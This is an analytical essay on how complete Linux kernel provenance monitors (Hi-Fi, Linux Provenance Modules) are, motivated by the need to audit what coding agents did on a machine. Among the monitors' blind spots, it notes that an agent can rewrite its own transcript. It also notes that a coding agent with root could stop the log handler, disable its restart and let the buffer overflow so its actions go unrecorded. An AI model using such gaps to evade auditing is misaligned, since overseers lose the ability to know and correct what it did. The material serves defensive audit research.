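# Completeness guarantees of reference-monitor provenance capture

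## Provenance monitors and why a missing record matters

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and which programs and files it passed through. Some databases keep provenance for their own tables, and some scientific workflow tools do so for their own jobs. Whole-system provenance covers every process (running program), file, and network connection on a computer, and the information that moves among them. A provenance monitor is a small trusted component, usually inside the operating system, that makes this record. After a break-in, investigators use the record to work out how the attacker got in and what the attacker changed.

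Coding agents have given such records a new use. These AI programs run commands, edit files and start other programs on a user's machine, and somebody may later need to establish what they did. An agent keeps its own transcript, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that the agent writes it to files that its own tools can modify. In an operating system, the kernel (the privileged core that controls the hardware) writes the audit trail instead. *Agent-Warden* (2026) applies this arrangement to agents, using a monitor in the Linux kernel to track which processes handle which files. Whether the monitor's record has gaps affects what an investigator can conclude from it.

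### A provenance graph and two searches

Suppose a coding agent starts a shell, a program that carries out text commands. The shell runs a script, which reads notes.txt and then starts a helper process. The helper receives a copy of the script's memory and writes report.txt. In a provenance graph, the processes and files are nodes, and each event is an edge pointing in the direction the information moved.

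| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts the shell | agent → shell |
| 2 | The shell starts the script | shell → script |
| 3 | The script reads notes.txt | notes.txt → script |
| 4 | The script starts the helper | script → helper |
| 5 | The helper writes report.txt | helper → report.txt |

In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues built an intrusion-tracing tool on edges of this kind and searched the graph in both directions. A backward search finds what caused a given result. From report.txt it leads to the helper, then to the script, then to notes.txt and the shell, and finally to the agent. The search takes times into account, so if the script had read another file at time 6, the search would leave that file out, because its contents could not have been in the memory that the helper received at time 4. A forward search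 finds what a given item affected. From notes.txt it reaches the script, the helper and report.txt.

If the edge for the read at time 3 is missing, the backward search from report.txt still leads to the agent but no longer to notes.txt, so the investigator learns who made the report but not what went into it. The forward search from notes.txt returns nothing. If the missing edge is instead the creation of the helper at time 4, the backward search stops at the helper, and the agent drops out of the history of report.txt. In both cases, every remaining entry is true. In *Hi-Fi*, their paper on the first whole-system provenance monitor, Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) warned that a missing entry could sever an important flow and that a spurious one could implicate an innocent process.

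A missing record is easy to notice when it leaves a helper process with no parent in the graph, since some process must have started it. A missing record of a file being read is harder to notice, because a file that nobody has read looks ordinary. There are also too many events for anyone to find the gap by eye. When King and colleagues released a worm among four test web servers, twenty minutes of activity produced 1,628,937 events.

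### Why "never" needs a complete record

One accurate entry is enough to support the claim "The script read notes.txt." The claim "The agent never touched payroll.txt" depends on the whole record, because it relies on the absence of entries. Let F be the set of flows that happened and R the set of flows in the record. If every flow in R is also in F, then any path in the record is a real path. The record is complete if every flow in F is also in R, in which case a path that is absent from the record did not occur. An investigator who writes "never" is relying on this completeness.

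A monitor can be complete and still record too much. If R holds every flow that *could* have happened (an over-approximation), a missing path still rules out a flow, but a recorded path is weaker evidence that one occurred. Any record made from outside a process has some of this weakness. The graph does not show what the script did with notes.txt in its own memory, so the path from notes.txt to report.txt means only that the text could have travelled. *SoK*, a survey of provenance-based auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes how this grows into "dependency explosion", where each output of a process appears to depend on all of its earlier inputs. For an agent process that runs for days, that would link nearly everything it wrote to everything it had read before.

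*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) discussed "tiger teams", groups that test a computer's security by trying to break into it. A break-in reveals a flaw, but Anderson concluded that if a team fails, which none was then known to have done, the system's security remains unknown. Similarly, finding no record of an event in a provenance graph does not show that the event didn't happen unless there is an independent reason to believe that the record has no gaps. The report set out what would count as such a reason for access control.

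### Anderson's reference monitor

Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it, even though any of them might be hostile. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a subject (a user or program) to use an object (a file, a device, another program) against a list of permitted uses. The monitor must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can remove the protection. It must run on every access. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and always runs.

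Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and the operating system ran with that memory check off, so the check did not always run. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Provenance monitors on Linux have the same problem, but worse, because they sit inside a kernel much larger than GCOS III, and a flaw anywhere in that kernel can undermine them.

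The concept also assumes positive identification of users, physical security, protected communications and properly working hardware, all of which Anderson said other measures had to supply.

### From checking accesses to recording them

McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a Secure and Efficient System for End-to-End Provenance*, applied the three requirements to provenance and introduced the term "provenance monitor". They observed that most designers of existing provenance systems trusted the monitored machine to report on itself reliably and assumed that nobody had compromised it. A provenance monitor must mediate all provenance-relevant operations, be isolated from the programs whose data it tracks, and have a design that is easy to verify. McDaniel and colleagues considered putting it in the kernel or in separate hardware that even a hostile operating system could not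 reach, such as a secure coprocessor or an intelligent disk controller.

Their definition requires the monitor to cover the provenance-relevant operations, "whatever these may be for a given application". A monitor can therefore be complete for one list of operations and miss everything outside it, so a claim of completeness means little until somebody writes out the list.

Provenance capture also differs from access control in that the monitor only has to see an access, not be able to refuse it. In *Poster*, which proposed the Linux Provenance Modules framework, Bates, Butler and Moyer therefore asked for complete observation, which they regarded as a subset of complete mediation. That seems right for the moment of access. But a reference monitor is finished once it allows or refuses the access, whereas a provenance monitor must still produce an entry that survives until someone reads it.

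### System calls and hooks in the Linux kernel

Ordinary programs cannot access the disk or the network directly, so they ask the kernel to do it through system calls such as open, read and write. To read notes.txt, the script stores the file's name in its own memory and calls open with the address of that name. The kernel copies the name, finds the matching inode (its internal object for a file), applies the ordinary permission checks and returns a number called a file descriptor. The script uses this number in its later read calls.

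A recorder can monitor system calls as they arrive, or it can monitor the kernel's own objects. Monitoring the calls is easy because a loadable module can intercept them by overwriting entries in the kernel's system-call table. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, rejected this approach for their access-control framework, in part because it is "not race-free".

Suppose the script has two threads, strands of execution that share the same memory. One thread calls open with the address of the text "notes.txt", and the recorder reads the text and logs notes.txt. The other thread then overwrites the text with "payroll.txt" before the kernel copies it, so the kernel opens payroll.txt. The log now shows an access to notes.txt that never happened and omits the access to payroll.txt. Engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Aqua Security's *Secure Tracing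 and Race Conditions*, part of the documentation for a recorder named Tracee, warns that Tracee can report that /bin/ls ran when the kernel actually ran /bin/bash.

File descriptors cause errors that are harder to notice. A read call carries only a number, so the recorder has to remember what that number refers to. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* describes how a sandbox called Janus got this wrong. A program could call dup2 to make descriptor 7 refer to another descriptor's socket, and Janus would go on treating it as the old type of network socket even if the new one was a different type. Experienced Unix programmers wrote the code, and other people looked at it for several years without noticing the mistake. A process can also receive an open file from another process without calling open. Garfinkel's warnings extend to tools that only trace calls. These tools are in some ways worse off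 than a sandbox, which can refuse calls that would make the effects of others hard to interpret.

A log of system calls also misses actions the kernel takes itself, as Pohly and colleagues pointed out, because the kernel does not make system calls. When the shell runs the script, the kernel may have to start an interpreter for it, and the log does not record that step.

Wright and colleagues' Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework places its checks deeper in the kernel, at hooks just before the code accesses an internal object. At each hook, the kernel calls a function in a security module, which decides whether subject S may perform operation OP on object OBJ. The kernel has already turned the name into an inode by this time, so a thread that rewrites the name in memory has no effect. The objects include processes, inodes (which represent pipes and sockets as well as files), open files,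 network packets, shared memory and message queues. Aqua Security offers LSM-based events as its remedy for the race.

Monitors at the LSM hooks, deeper in the kernel, can miss failed attempts because Wright and colleagues built LSM for access control, not auditing. When the kernel's ordinary checks have already refused a request, the kernel generally does not call the module. If the script tries to open payroll.txt and the file's permissions forbid it, a monitor at the hooks may not record the attempt. The record of flows is still complete because no information moved, but an investigator can't tell from it whether the agent tried to open the file. Inam and colleagues count this as a notable drawback. Linux's standard audit system, which works mainly at the system-call boundary, can log failed attempts.

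Inam and colleagues value the hooks mainly because researchers have already scrutinised their placement, so a recorder built on them inherits that assurance. The original design came without it. UC Riverside's lecture slides *Linux Security Modules* (2025) report that Cowan, one of the framework's lead developers, answered "We don't" when asked how anybody knew that mediation was complete.

The slides also show a race condition that Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger found in 2002, which occurs after a hook has run. In Linux 2.4.9, a function obtained a file's internal object and had the module check it, but then passed on only the descriptor number. A later function looked up the number again, and another thread could have pointed it at a different file in the meantime. Placing a hook close to the object helps only if the code that follows uses the same object.

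### Four questions to ask of a missing edge

Suppose the script received the contents of notes.txt, but the graph has no edge from notes.txt to the script. The fault may lie in any of four places, and evidence about one does not show whether the others are at fault.

Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run is meant to ensure that every operation is mediated. If the script maps notes.txt into its memory instead of calling read, the kernel calls a hook when it sets up the mapping. Pohly and colleagues explain that the kernel does not mediate the memory accesses that follow, so a monitor has to assume from the mapping alone that information flowed.

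A hook can run without leaving an entry in the provenance record. Designers choose which hooks their monitor uses, and administrators may narrow the choice further. Bates and colleagues tested a module that records only what a policy selects. For a kernel compilation that fell outside the policy, the module cut storage by 82% by leaving out entries.

A provenance record can be lost after it is captured. In Hi-Fi, a collector inside the kernel writes entries to a buffer, and a separate program outside the kernel carries them to storage. An entry can disappear anywhere along that route. Log-reduction methods also remove entries deliberately. Of the eight that Inam and colleagues evaluated, the most aggressive shrank the logs by 87.3%. These methods aim to discard what an investigation won't need, but somebody has to decide in advance what that is. An agent's transcript can also lose entries,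 since the agent's own tools can rewrite it.

A provenance record may attribute an operation to the wrong actor, because kernel hooks see processes and credentials, and the kernel does not represent an agent's task or the user request behind it. King and colleagues describe a network service that handles a series of requests in one process. After a break-in, the compromise appears to depend on every earlier request. A helper that served two agents would mix their histories in the same way.

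A recorder inside the agent application has the information that the kernel lacks. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an AI research assistant, logs each tool call together with its run, the model in use, and the files that the call read and wrote. But when the application hands work to specialist agents, it reconstructs that work afterwards from their own records instead of observing it directly. It also fingerprints their files when it collects them, which may be later than when they were written. If another process altered a specialist's report.txt in between, a reader of the log would attribute the change to the specialist.

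## Hi-Fi: the first whole-system provenance monitor

Pohly and colleagues wanted Hi-Fi's record to have "fidelity", meaning that it is complete and matches what happened. They derived this property from Anderson's three requirements. If nobody can tamper with the monitor, it will not write false entries. If the monitor mediates every access, including those the kernel makes for itself, every legitimate event is recorded. And if the monitor is simple enough to verify, its users can be certain that it meets the other two requirements.

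This derivation skips a step, because each entry still has to reach storage after the monitor's code has run. Someone also has to verify the monitor. Hi-Fi is small, at 1,566 lines of code according to *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* by Bates, Tian and colleagues, but Pohly and colleagues did not prove anything about it. They relied on other researchers' repeated analysis of where the LSM hooks are placed. According to *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control Systems in Linux*, that analysis had addressed only access control, not information flow.

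Pohly and colleagues give the example of a worm that infects a web server's PHP program and starts a background process that contacts the attacker for instructions. The administrator notices the connections, traces one back to the compromised server thread, and searches forward to find the altered PHP program. This works only if the record includes the background process, even if that process never writes a file. Some earlier recorders intercepted only selected system calls (ten in PASSv2, about seventy-five in Forensix). Another, Story Book, worked at the file-system layer, so it could record all file activity but not the rest of the system.

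Hi-Fi treats processes, pipes, messages and network data as objects in their own right. Bates, Tian and colleagues point out that its designers coined the term "whole-system provenance" without explicitly defining it. In practice, the list of hooks defines what Hi-Fi covers.

### The collector, the buffer and the handler

Hi-Fi consists of a collector, a relay, and a handler. The collector is a Linux security module that writes one or more entries to the relay each time one of its hooks runs. The relay is a fixed-size buffer in kernel memory that programs can read like a file. The handler, an ordinary program outside the kernel, reads the relay and stores the entries. In the experiments it copied them to disk, but an administrator could replace it with a script that sends them to another machine.

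Twenty-five hooks produce the entries, each of which records the type of action, the actor, the object and some context. For example, when a user starts compiling a kernel, the entry records that actor 508 executed inode 982 on the root file system, along with the command's full arguments and environment variables.

| Kernel object | Hooks | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Inode | 8 | Creating, deleting, linking and renaming files, changing their attributes, checking permissions |
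| Open file | 2 | Reads, writes and memory mappings |
| Program | 2 | Program execution |
| Credential | 4 | Actors appearing and disappearing, changes of user |
| Socket | 6 | Sending and receiving data |
| Message queue | 2 | Sending and receiving messages |
| Shared memory | 1 | Attaching a shared segment |

Bates, Butler and Moyer (2014), in *Linux Provenance Modules*, criticised Hi-Fi for using just 25 of LSM's roughly 170 hooks. The ratio is weak evidence of incompleteness, since a hook can guard an operation that moves no data, and Pohly and colleagues added three of the 25 themselves. But the list does have gaps. It has no hook for semaphores, counters that processes share to coordinate their work, and one process can pass information to another by changing a counter.

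The actors in Hi-Fi's log are credentials, the kernel structures that hold user and group identity. The kernel makes a new credential when a process starts another or changes user. It also uses credentials for its own actions, so Hi-Fi can record those too. The collector gives each credential a small number and reuses the number once the credential is gone. A reader of the log therefore needs the creation and removal entries to tell apart successive actors with the same number. If both the removal entry for one actor and the creation entry for the next were lost, the two would look like one.

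Hi-Fi treats the memory of each process as a black box. Bates, Tian and colleagues illustrate the effect with mogrify, which converts batches of images. When it turns a.png and b.png into a.jpg and b.jpg, a recorder in the kernel has to link each output to both inputs. *ProTracer* (2016) describes one remedy, which is to divide a program's execution into units and link each output only to the inputs that came before it in the same unit. This removes false links, but a mistake in the division could remove a true one. Hi-Fi avoids this risk by not dividing the execution.

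### Files, pipes, message queues and sockets

Files are the simplest case. One hook covers both reads and writes, and it receives the actor, the open file and whether the access is a read or a write. Hi-Fi identifies a file by its inode number and a file system identifier, so a file on a USB drive keeps its identity when someone moves the drive to another computer.

Hi-Fi does not number the versions of a file. If the script rewrites report.txt while another process is reading it, the log may not show which contents the reader received. Bates, Tian and colleagues found that a program outside the kernel could not reliably determine this afterwards because of races between kernel events.

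Several processes can write to and read from the same pipe, so Hi-Fi cannot draw an edge directly from writer to reader. It treats the pipe as a file-like object between them. If two processes write to a pipe, any process that reads from it may appear to depend on both. Message queues allow more precision because LSM handles each message separately. Hi-Fi gives each message its own identifier and records in the log which process received it, even if messages arrive out of order.

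Hi-Fi treats a receiving socket's queue of incoming data as a file that the sender writes and the receiver reads. The sender has to log the queue's identifier, but the queue may be on another machine, so the sender chooses the identifier and sends it in the options field of the packet header. The identifier combines a random value chosen at boot with a counter, so it should never repeat. A TCP connection carries a continuous stream and needs one identifier for each endpoint, while UDP sends separate packets, called datagrams, that each need their own.

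An investigator can then match a "send" entry on one machine with a "receive" entry on another if both machines run Hi-Fi. Data from any other machine appears as "unknown". Pohly and colleagues implemented this only for TCP and UDP, but said that similar techniques would work for other protocols and for raw sockets, which let a program build its own packets.

Bates, Tian and colleagues found two weaknesses in the scheme. First, an attacker on the network can strip the identifiers from packets, which breaks the link between the two logs. Pohly and colleagues had advised protecting the traffic with a standard such as IPsec. Second, Hi-Fi left out the addresses of remote machines because a dishonest sender could forge them, and without the addresses Bates and colleagues could not interpret the identifiers.

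### Memory mappings

When a process maps a file into its memory, Hi-Fi logs the mapping and the access the process requested (read, write or both), but the kernel does not mediate later accesses to the mapped memory. Pohly and colleagues say that mediation is still complete "if we conservatively assume that flows via memory-mapped files take place whenever possible". They treat shared memory the same way.

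Suppose the script and its helper both map a file called shared.dat.

| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 1 | The helper maps shared.dat for reading |
| 2 | The script maps shared.dat for writing |
| 3 | The script reads payroll.txt |
| 4 | The helper writes report.txt |

Between times 3 and 4, the script could have copied payroll.txt into shared.dat and the helper could have read it there. The log has no entry for either step. A backward search from report.txt reaches the helper, then shared.dat, then the script. But if the search treats the script's mapping as a single event at time 2, it misses payroll.txt, which the script read later. To follow the rule, the search has to treat the edge from the script to shared.dat as open from time 2 onwards.

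The collector logs the mapping but leaves whoever analyses the log to apply the assumption. None of the 25 hooks marks the end of a mapping, so the analyst may have to assume that the flow remained possible until the process exited. Linux also lets a process change the access permissions on mapped memory by calling mprotect. Hi-Fi has no hook there, so a mapping it logged as read-only could later become writable without Hi-Fi recording the change.

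Even when the analyst applies the rule correctly, "complete mediation" of mapped files means only that the monitor observes every opportunity for access, not every access. The record becomes an over-approximation, so a path through shared.dat shows only that the two processes could have communicated. This conflicts with the other half of fidelity, which requires the record to match actual events. Whenever two processes map the same file without passing anything through it, the rule produces the spurious entries that Pohly and colleagues had warned about.

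They also assumed, without proof, that the monitor catches every flow. Georget, Jaume and colleagues later took up that problem formally in *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (2017).

### New hooks for messages and datagrams

LSM's hooks were not enough for network data. The existing hook for receiving a message runs before the process tries to receive it, which suits access control because the module can still deny the request. But the process may start waiting long before anyone sends a message, so a log made at that hook could show the message arriving before it was sent. Pohly and colleagues added a hook that runs after the message arrives and before the kernel hands it to the process.

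Datagrams needed two more hooks. The only existing socket hook that handled them one at a time ran during the interrupt when a datagram arrived. The kernel isn't acting for the receiving process at that point, so the hook can't identify it. Logging one sender and one receiver for each datagram also isn't always enough, because Linux lets several processes add data to a datagram before it leaves. Processes that share a socket can also each read the same datagram, by using an option that leaves it in the queue. Pohly and colleagues therefore placed one hook where the kernel appends data to an outgoing datagram and another where it takes a datagram from the receive queue. Each hook runs once for every process involved.

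These additions weaken Hi-Fi's general argument that it can rely on LSM for complete mediation. LSM still lacked these hooks after years of work because access control did not need them. Pohly and colleagues found the gaps while working out how sockets behave, and similar gaps could remain in parts of the kernel they studied less closely.

### Where the record begins and ends

Pohly and colleagues describe Hi-Fi as the first system to collect a complete record from early kernel initialization through shutdown. The relay needs the kernel's file-system layer, which starts after the security modules, so the collector keeps its entries in a temporary buffer until the relay exists. One kilobyte was enough on the kernel they inspected. Hi-Fi does not record what the kernel does before the security module starts.

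The relay can also lose entries. It holds them while the handler is starting or after it crashes, and the init process restarts a crashed handler automatically. But the relay has a fixed size, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *relay interface (formerly relayfs)*, data will be lost if the reader is absent or too slow. When the buffer is full, the relay either overwrites old entries or drops new ones, depending on its mode. The ordinary write function returns no value, so the collector has to check separately whether the buffer is full. Pohly and colleagues let administrators set a larger buffer at boot, which makes losses less likely but does not rule them out.

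At shutdown, Linux stops processes in no particular order, so some may outlive the handler. Pohly and colleagues changed the shutdown script to run the handler once more after every other process has stopped, just before the system unmounts its file systems. The handler saves what is left in the relay and exits, so no record is saved of anything the kernel does afterwards.

Files that existed before Hi-Fi was installed are another gap. In principle, an investigator could reconstruct a whole file system from a record that began when it was empty. But Linux cannot mount a file system without a root directory, and the program mkfs creates that directory by writing directly to the block device (the disk as a plain sequence of blocks). Hi-Fi can log a write to the device, but it does not log the usual entries for creating a file or directory.

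To fill this gap, Pohly and colleagues wrote a utility called pbang, short for "provenance Big Bang". It goes through an existing file system and writes entries for each file's existence, attributes and names. The graph then has a node for every file but no earlier history. If notes.txt existed before pbang ran, the record cannot show who wrote it. Any other program that can write to the block device could also change a file's contents without leaving an entry for that file.

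Hi-Fi deliberately doesn't log most of what its handler, the program that reads the provenance log, does. In early prototypes, the log kept growing even when the machine was idle. Each time the handler read the log, it triggered a hook, the collector logged the read, and the handler then had to read that new entry too. Pohly and colleagues made the handler "provenance-opaque", so that Hi-Fi records it only when it makes significant changes to the file system. An attribute on the program file marks the handler as opaque, and any process it starts inherits the exemption. An attacker who took over the handler could read payroll.txt and send it across the network, and Hi-Fi would log neither action.

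### Attackers with root access

Pohly and colleagues claim that Hi-Fi's provenance collection keeps its fidelity under any compromise outside the kernel. They accept that an attacker who controls the kernel can tamper with the collector, and they suggest write-once storage to protect entries made before the kernel was compromised.

Bates, Butler and Moyer dispute the claim. Hi-Fi protects the collector, but the handler and the stored log are outside the kernel. A security policy from a module such as SELinux could protect them even from root, the administrator account. But Hi-Fi occupies the kernel's slot for a security module, so SELinux can't run alongside it. Bates and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises a process running as root can subvert the monitor.

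Their objection seems right for the system as a whole. Pohly and colleagues limited their definition of a threat to attacks on the record "during collection", which may exclude the later deletion of a stored log. But collection includes the handler, and a root user, or a coding agent with root access, could stop the handler, change the setting that restarts it and wait for the relay to fill up. Sending entries to an append-only server, as the administrator does in the worm example, protects only the entries that have already left the machine.

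### What the evaluation tested

Pohly and colleagues timed nine common system calls with and without Hi-Fi. For most, the two times were within 1% of each other. With Hi-Fi, starting a program took 3.2% longer and reading took 6.2% longer. Compiling a Linux kernel took 110 seconds instead of 107, which is the basis for their figure of under 3% overhead on "I/O-bound" work. A benchmark that stresses the disk ran at the same speed either way.

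The figures for single calls probably understate Hi-Fi's overhead. Pohly and colleagues timed the calls with strace, which slows each call by intercepting it, and a read took 13.7 microseconds even without Hi-Fi. Bates and colleagues later tested an extended version of Hi-Fi with a different benchmark on another machine. Minimal reads and writes took 0.21 microseconds without recording and 0.32 with it, an increase of 52%. Compiling a kernel took 2.7% longer, close to the original result, so the overhead for a realistic job does seem to be low.

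To test the record itself, Pohly and colleagues ran Hi-Fi on three virtual machines. They launched malware from the first machine, infected the second through an insecure network service, and let it spread to the third. They wrote the malware themselves, following Symantec's descriptions of real Linux worms and viruses. It altered startup scripts, replaced system programs, added an administrator account, opened a remote shell and stole the file of password hashes. They also simulated the full life cycle of a worm called Adore.

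Every behaviour they tried appeared in the log in some form. After they filtered the log to show only the vulnerable service and its descendant processes, they could find each behaviour by reading the entries. The entries don't always give much detail. When the malware stole the password file, uploading it to a web server and sending it directly to a network port produced the same two entries, a read and a send.

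These tests show that Hi-Fi's record is useful for investigating ordinary malware, but not that it is complete. Pohly and colleagues chose the behaviours in advance and checked that each left a trace, so other flows from the same program could have gone unrecorded. Measuring completeness would have required comparing the log with an independent list of every flow that occurred. Proving it would have required showing that every route by which the kernel can move data passes through a hook.

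The malware was also not written to evade Hi-Fi. It read and wrote files, started programs and used sockets, all operations that Hi-Fi's designers had built hooks for. The designers did not test malware that passed data through a semaphore or wrote directly to the block device. Even their filter relied on a complete log, since a process whose creation was missing would not have appeared among the descendants of the vulnerable service.

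## Linux Provenance Modules: completeness inherited from access control

Hi-Fi's designers never defined the provenance they meant to capture, and Hi-Fi took the kernel slot that SELinux needed, so SELinux could not protect Hi-Fi's log. Bates and colleagues addressed both problems with Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), a kernel patch that adds separate provenance hooks alongside those of Linux Security Modules (LSM). Developers write provenance modules for these hooks, much as they write security modules for LSM. The main one, Provmon, is an extended version of Hi-Fi. Unlike Hi-Fi's designers, Bates and colleagues also argued that their monitor misses nothing.

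### Controlled data types

Bates and colleagues compared Hi-Fi with three other recorders, SPADE, LineageFS and PASS. All four dealt only with operations on "controlled data types", the kernel structures through which programs reach files, network data and one another. Bates and colleagues therefore defined whole-system provenance as a complete description of users and groups, the processes they control, and how those processes interact with controlled data types while the system runs.

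They list the types as files, inodes, superblocks (which describe mounted file systems), socket buffers (which hold network data), messages between processes, message queues, semaphores and shared memory. Any list is progress, because McDaniel and colleagues had left each application to define "provenance-relevant operations". This one also includes semaphores, which Hi-Fi's hooks did not cover.

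The list comes from access control. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) drew it up in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* to check whether LSM's hooks guard the kernel properly. Their version also names processes, kernel modules, network devices and sockets. They assumed that controlling these types was enough to control the kernel's other objects. They noted that a bug might let a program bypass these controls, but left that for others to verify. The list is a judgement about where to put access checks, not the result of tracing every route that data can take.

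LPM's goals adapt Anderson's three requirements. To be complete, LPM must be able to observe all information flows that pass through controlled data types. To be tamperproof, its trusted computing base (the kernel mechanisms, the recorder program and the storage) must resist interference from ordinary programs. To be verifiable, it must be possible to show that LPM works correctly, and local and remote users must be able to check that the machine is running the provenance kernel. Most of the difficulties with LPM's guarantee arise because LPM defines provenance in terms of *interactions* with kernel objects but completeness in terms of *flows* of information.

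### Opening a file under LPM

Suppose the script from the earlier example opens notes.txt. The kernel then does the following:

1. It finds the file's inode and checks the request for errors.
2. It applies the ordinary file permissions.
3. It calls the LSM hook, where SELinux allows or refuses the access.
4. If SELinux allows it, the kernel calls the provenance hook, where Provmon creates an entry and reports whether it succeeded.
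5. If Provmon succeeded, the kernel accesses the inode.

LPM has more than 170 provenance hooks, one directly below each LSM authorization hook. In the 2014 version, Bates and colleagues counted 38 for inodes, 35 for sockets, 30 for processes and 19 for semaphores, among others. A hook does nothing until a module supplies a function for it, so these numbers describe what a module could record. ProvWalls, a later module built on Provmon, used 45 hooks.

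Bates and colleagues put the provenance hook after the LSM hook so that the record would contain only authorised events. They had considered running provenance capture as one of several stacked security modules, but it might then have recorded an access that another module went on to refuse. Because of the hook's placement, LPM cannot record denied attempts. Bates and colleagues say these belong in SELinux's own log because no data was processed, but that log would also omit any attempt that ordinary file permissions had already blocked.

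An authorised operation can also fail. Bates and colleagues printed the kernel function that lists a directory, with their hook added. Once LSM approves the request, the provenance hook records a read. The kernel then waits for a lock on the directory, and the process may die during the wait. The kernel may also get the lock and find that the directory has been deleted. In either case nothing is read, but the entry remains. An edge in LPM's graph therefore means that the kernel permitted an access. This doesn't make the record incomplete, but an investigator cannot treat every edge as a flow that happened.

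### The inheritance argument

Bates and colleagues concede that "we have not conducted an independent formal verification of LPM". In its place they argue from the earlier work on LSM:

1. Every interaction with a controlled data type is security-sensitive.
2. An LSM authorization hook comes before every security-sensitive operation.
3. A provenance hook follows every LSM authorization hook.
4. Therefore, a provenance hook lies on every path to an operation on a controlled data type, and LPM can record all such operations.

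The claim that a provenance hook follows every LSM hook is the easiest to accept, since anyone can compare the two sets in the source code. But it covers only where the hooks are. Provmon must still use the right hooks and write correct entries, and no study of LSM covers its code. Bates and colleagues made Provmon by changing 723 of Hi-Fi's 1,566 lines and adding 728.

Bates and colleagues say it has been formally verified that LSM hooks come before every security-sensitive operation, and they cite studies of hook placement. One is by Zhang and colleagues, who had also tested the hooks on a running kernel (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002, *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*). This work found misplaced hooks, so "verified" is too strong. Zhang and colleagues analysed Linux 2.4.9, whereas LPM ran on Red Hat's version of 2.6.32. Their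 result applies to LPM's kernel only if nobody added an unguarded path between the two versions.

The same problem comes back with every new kernel. The Linux Provenance Modules project (2015) released its code with a Red Hat kernel and promised a version for mainline Linux soon. Pasquier, Han and colleagues later reported in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* that two of them had worked on PASS and LPM, had struggled to keep both systems up to date with new releases, and had eventually declared the code unmaintainable.

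Bates and colleagues stipulate the remaining claim, that every interaction with a controlled data type is security-sensitive. This lets them use evidence about security to draw a conclusion about provenance. But security and provenance don't always need the same hooks, as Hi-Fi's additions had shown, and LPM had to keep the one for received messages. In 2014, Bates and colleagues acknowledged that other accesses might turn out to matter only for provenance, and they claimed coverage only of accesses "of a security-sensitive nature", a more cautious claim that fits the evidence better.

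### From authorised access to information flow

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is about operations on kernel objects, while completeness requires LPM to observe flows. Zhang and colleagues define a controlled operation as any code that reads or writes a field of one of the listed structures. An inode is such a structure, but the text of notes.txt is in memory pages that the kernel finds through the inode, not in the inode's fields. The difference hardly matters when the script makes an ordinary read call, because the hook runs before the kernel copies the text.

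When the script maps notes.txt into its own memory and first touches a page that isn't loaded, the processor interrupts it and the kernel fetches the page from the file. Zhang and colleagues found no hook on that path. They raised this with the LSM developers and learned that checks on each read were optional and meant only for files that were not mapped. This is reasonable for access control, where a module has already approved the mapping. But Bates and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a hook comes before every sensitive operation, even though that study found a file read with no hook before it. Adding a hook there wouldn't solve the problem, since later reads of a loaded page bypass the kernel, as they did under Hi-Fi.

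Provmon can also record the wrong version of a file, because its hooks run before the kernel copies any data. It gives files version numbers, which Hi-Fi lacked, and raises the number at each write. Suppose the helper asks to read report.txt at version 4, and Provmon records that. Before the kernel copies the text, another process gets permission to write, Provmon moves the file to version 5, and the new text goes in. The helper could then receive the new text while the record shows that it read version 4. A backward search from the helper would miss the writer, even though every hook had run and every entry had reached storage.

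Bates and colleagues acknowledge that LPM cannot detect side channels, in which one process signals to another through, for example, the timing of its actions or its effect on the processor's cache. They also acknowledge that it cannot track text through the clipboard of a graphical desktop, so it treats anything pasted as possibly dependent on every file that was open for reading.

These gaps reflect LSM's original purpose, which was access control. Skalka, Darais and colleagues observe in *Types and Abstract Interpretation for Authorization Hook Advice* that programmers often intend authorization hooks to control information flow, but "typically in an ad-hoc manner". *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control Systems in Linux* checked LSM's hooks directly against information flows and found flaws.

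The inheritance argument does support the narrower claim that LPM has the opportunity to record every authorised access to the listed objects, provided the kernel's LSM hooks are correctly placed. The documentation for CamFlow, a later successor to LPM, also bases its completeness guarantee on the operating system's reference monitor. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* describes another later recorder that uses the LSM hooks.

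### Refusing operations that cannot be recorded

Bates and colleagues had argued that a provenance monitor needs only to observe, since refusing access is the reference monitor's job. In 2014, they considered enforcing this by having the provenance hooks return no value, so that a module could not interfere with the kernel. They gave up the idea because the kernel can run out of memory while a module is creating an entry, and letting the operation proceed would then leave a gap in the record. LPM's hooks therefore return an error when recording fails, and the kernel refuses the operation.

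Bates and colleagues say that if an attacker uses up the resources LPM needs, the kernel will refuse all operations and the machine will stop working. They accept this because the record stays accurate. An investigator would probably agree, but the operator of a busy server might prefer a gap in the log to an outage.

The rule also works only if the kernel code checks the result at every hook. Two code samples that Bates and colleagues published in 2014 do not follow the rule. In one, the directory-listing code calls the provenance hook and ignores the result. In the other, a function that records outgoing messages reports success whether or not its entry reached the buffer. Both samples come from an early version, but they show that a correctly placed hook can still let an unrecorded operation through.

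LPM can refuse an operation if it fails to create a provenance entry, but not if the entry is later lost. It passes entries through the same kind of relay buffer as Hi-Fi to a program outside the kernel, which stores them. If this recorder falls behind, the operation has already gone ahead. Compiling a kernel took about ten minutes and produced 3.7 GB of raw provenance. One recorder, which compresses the entries, handled up to 400,000 events per second, while another, which builds a searchable graph in memory, handled just over 150,000.

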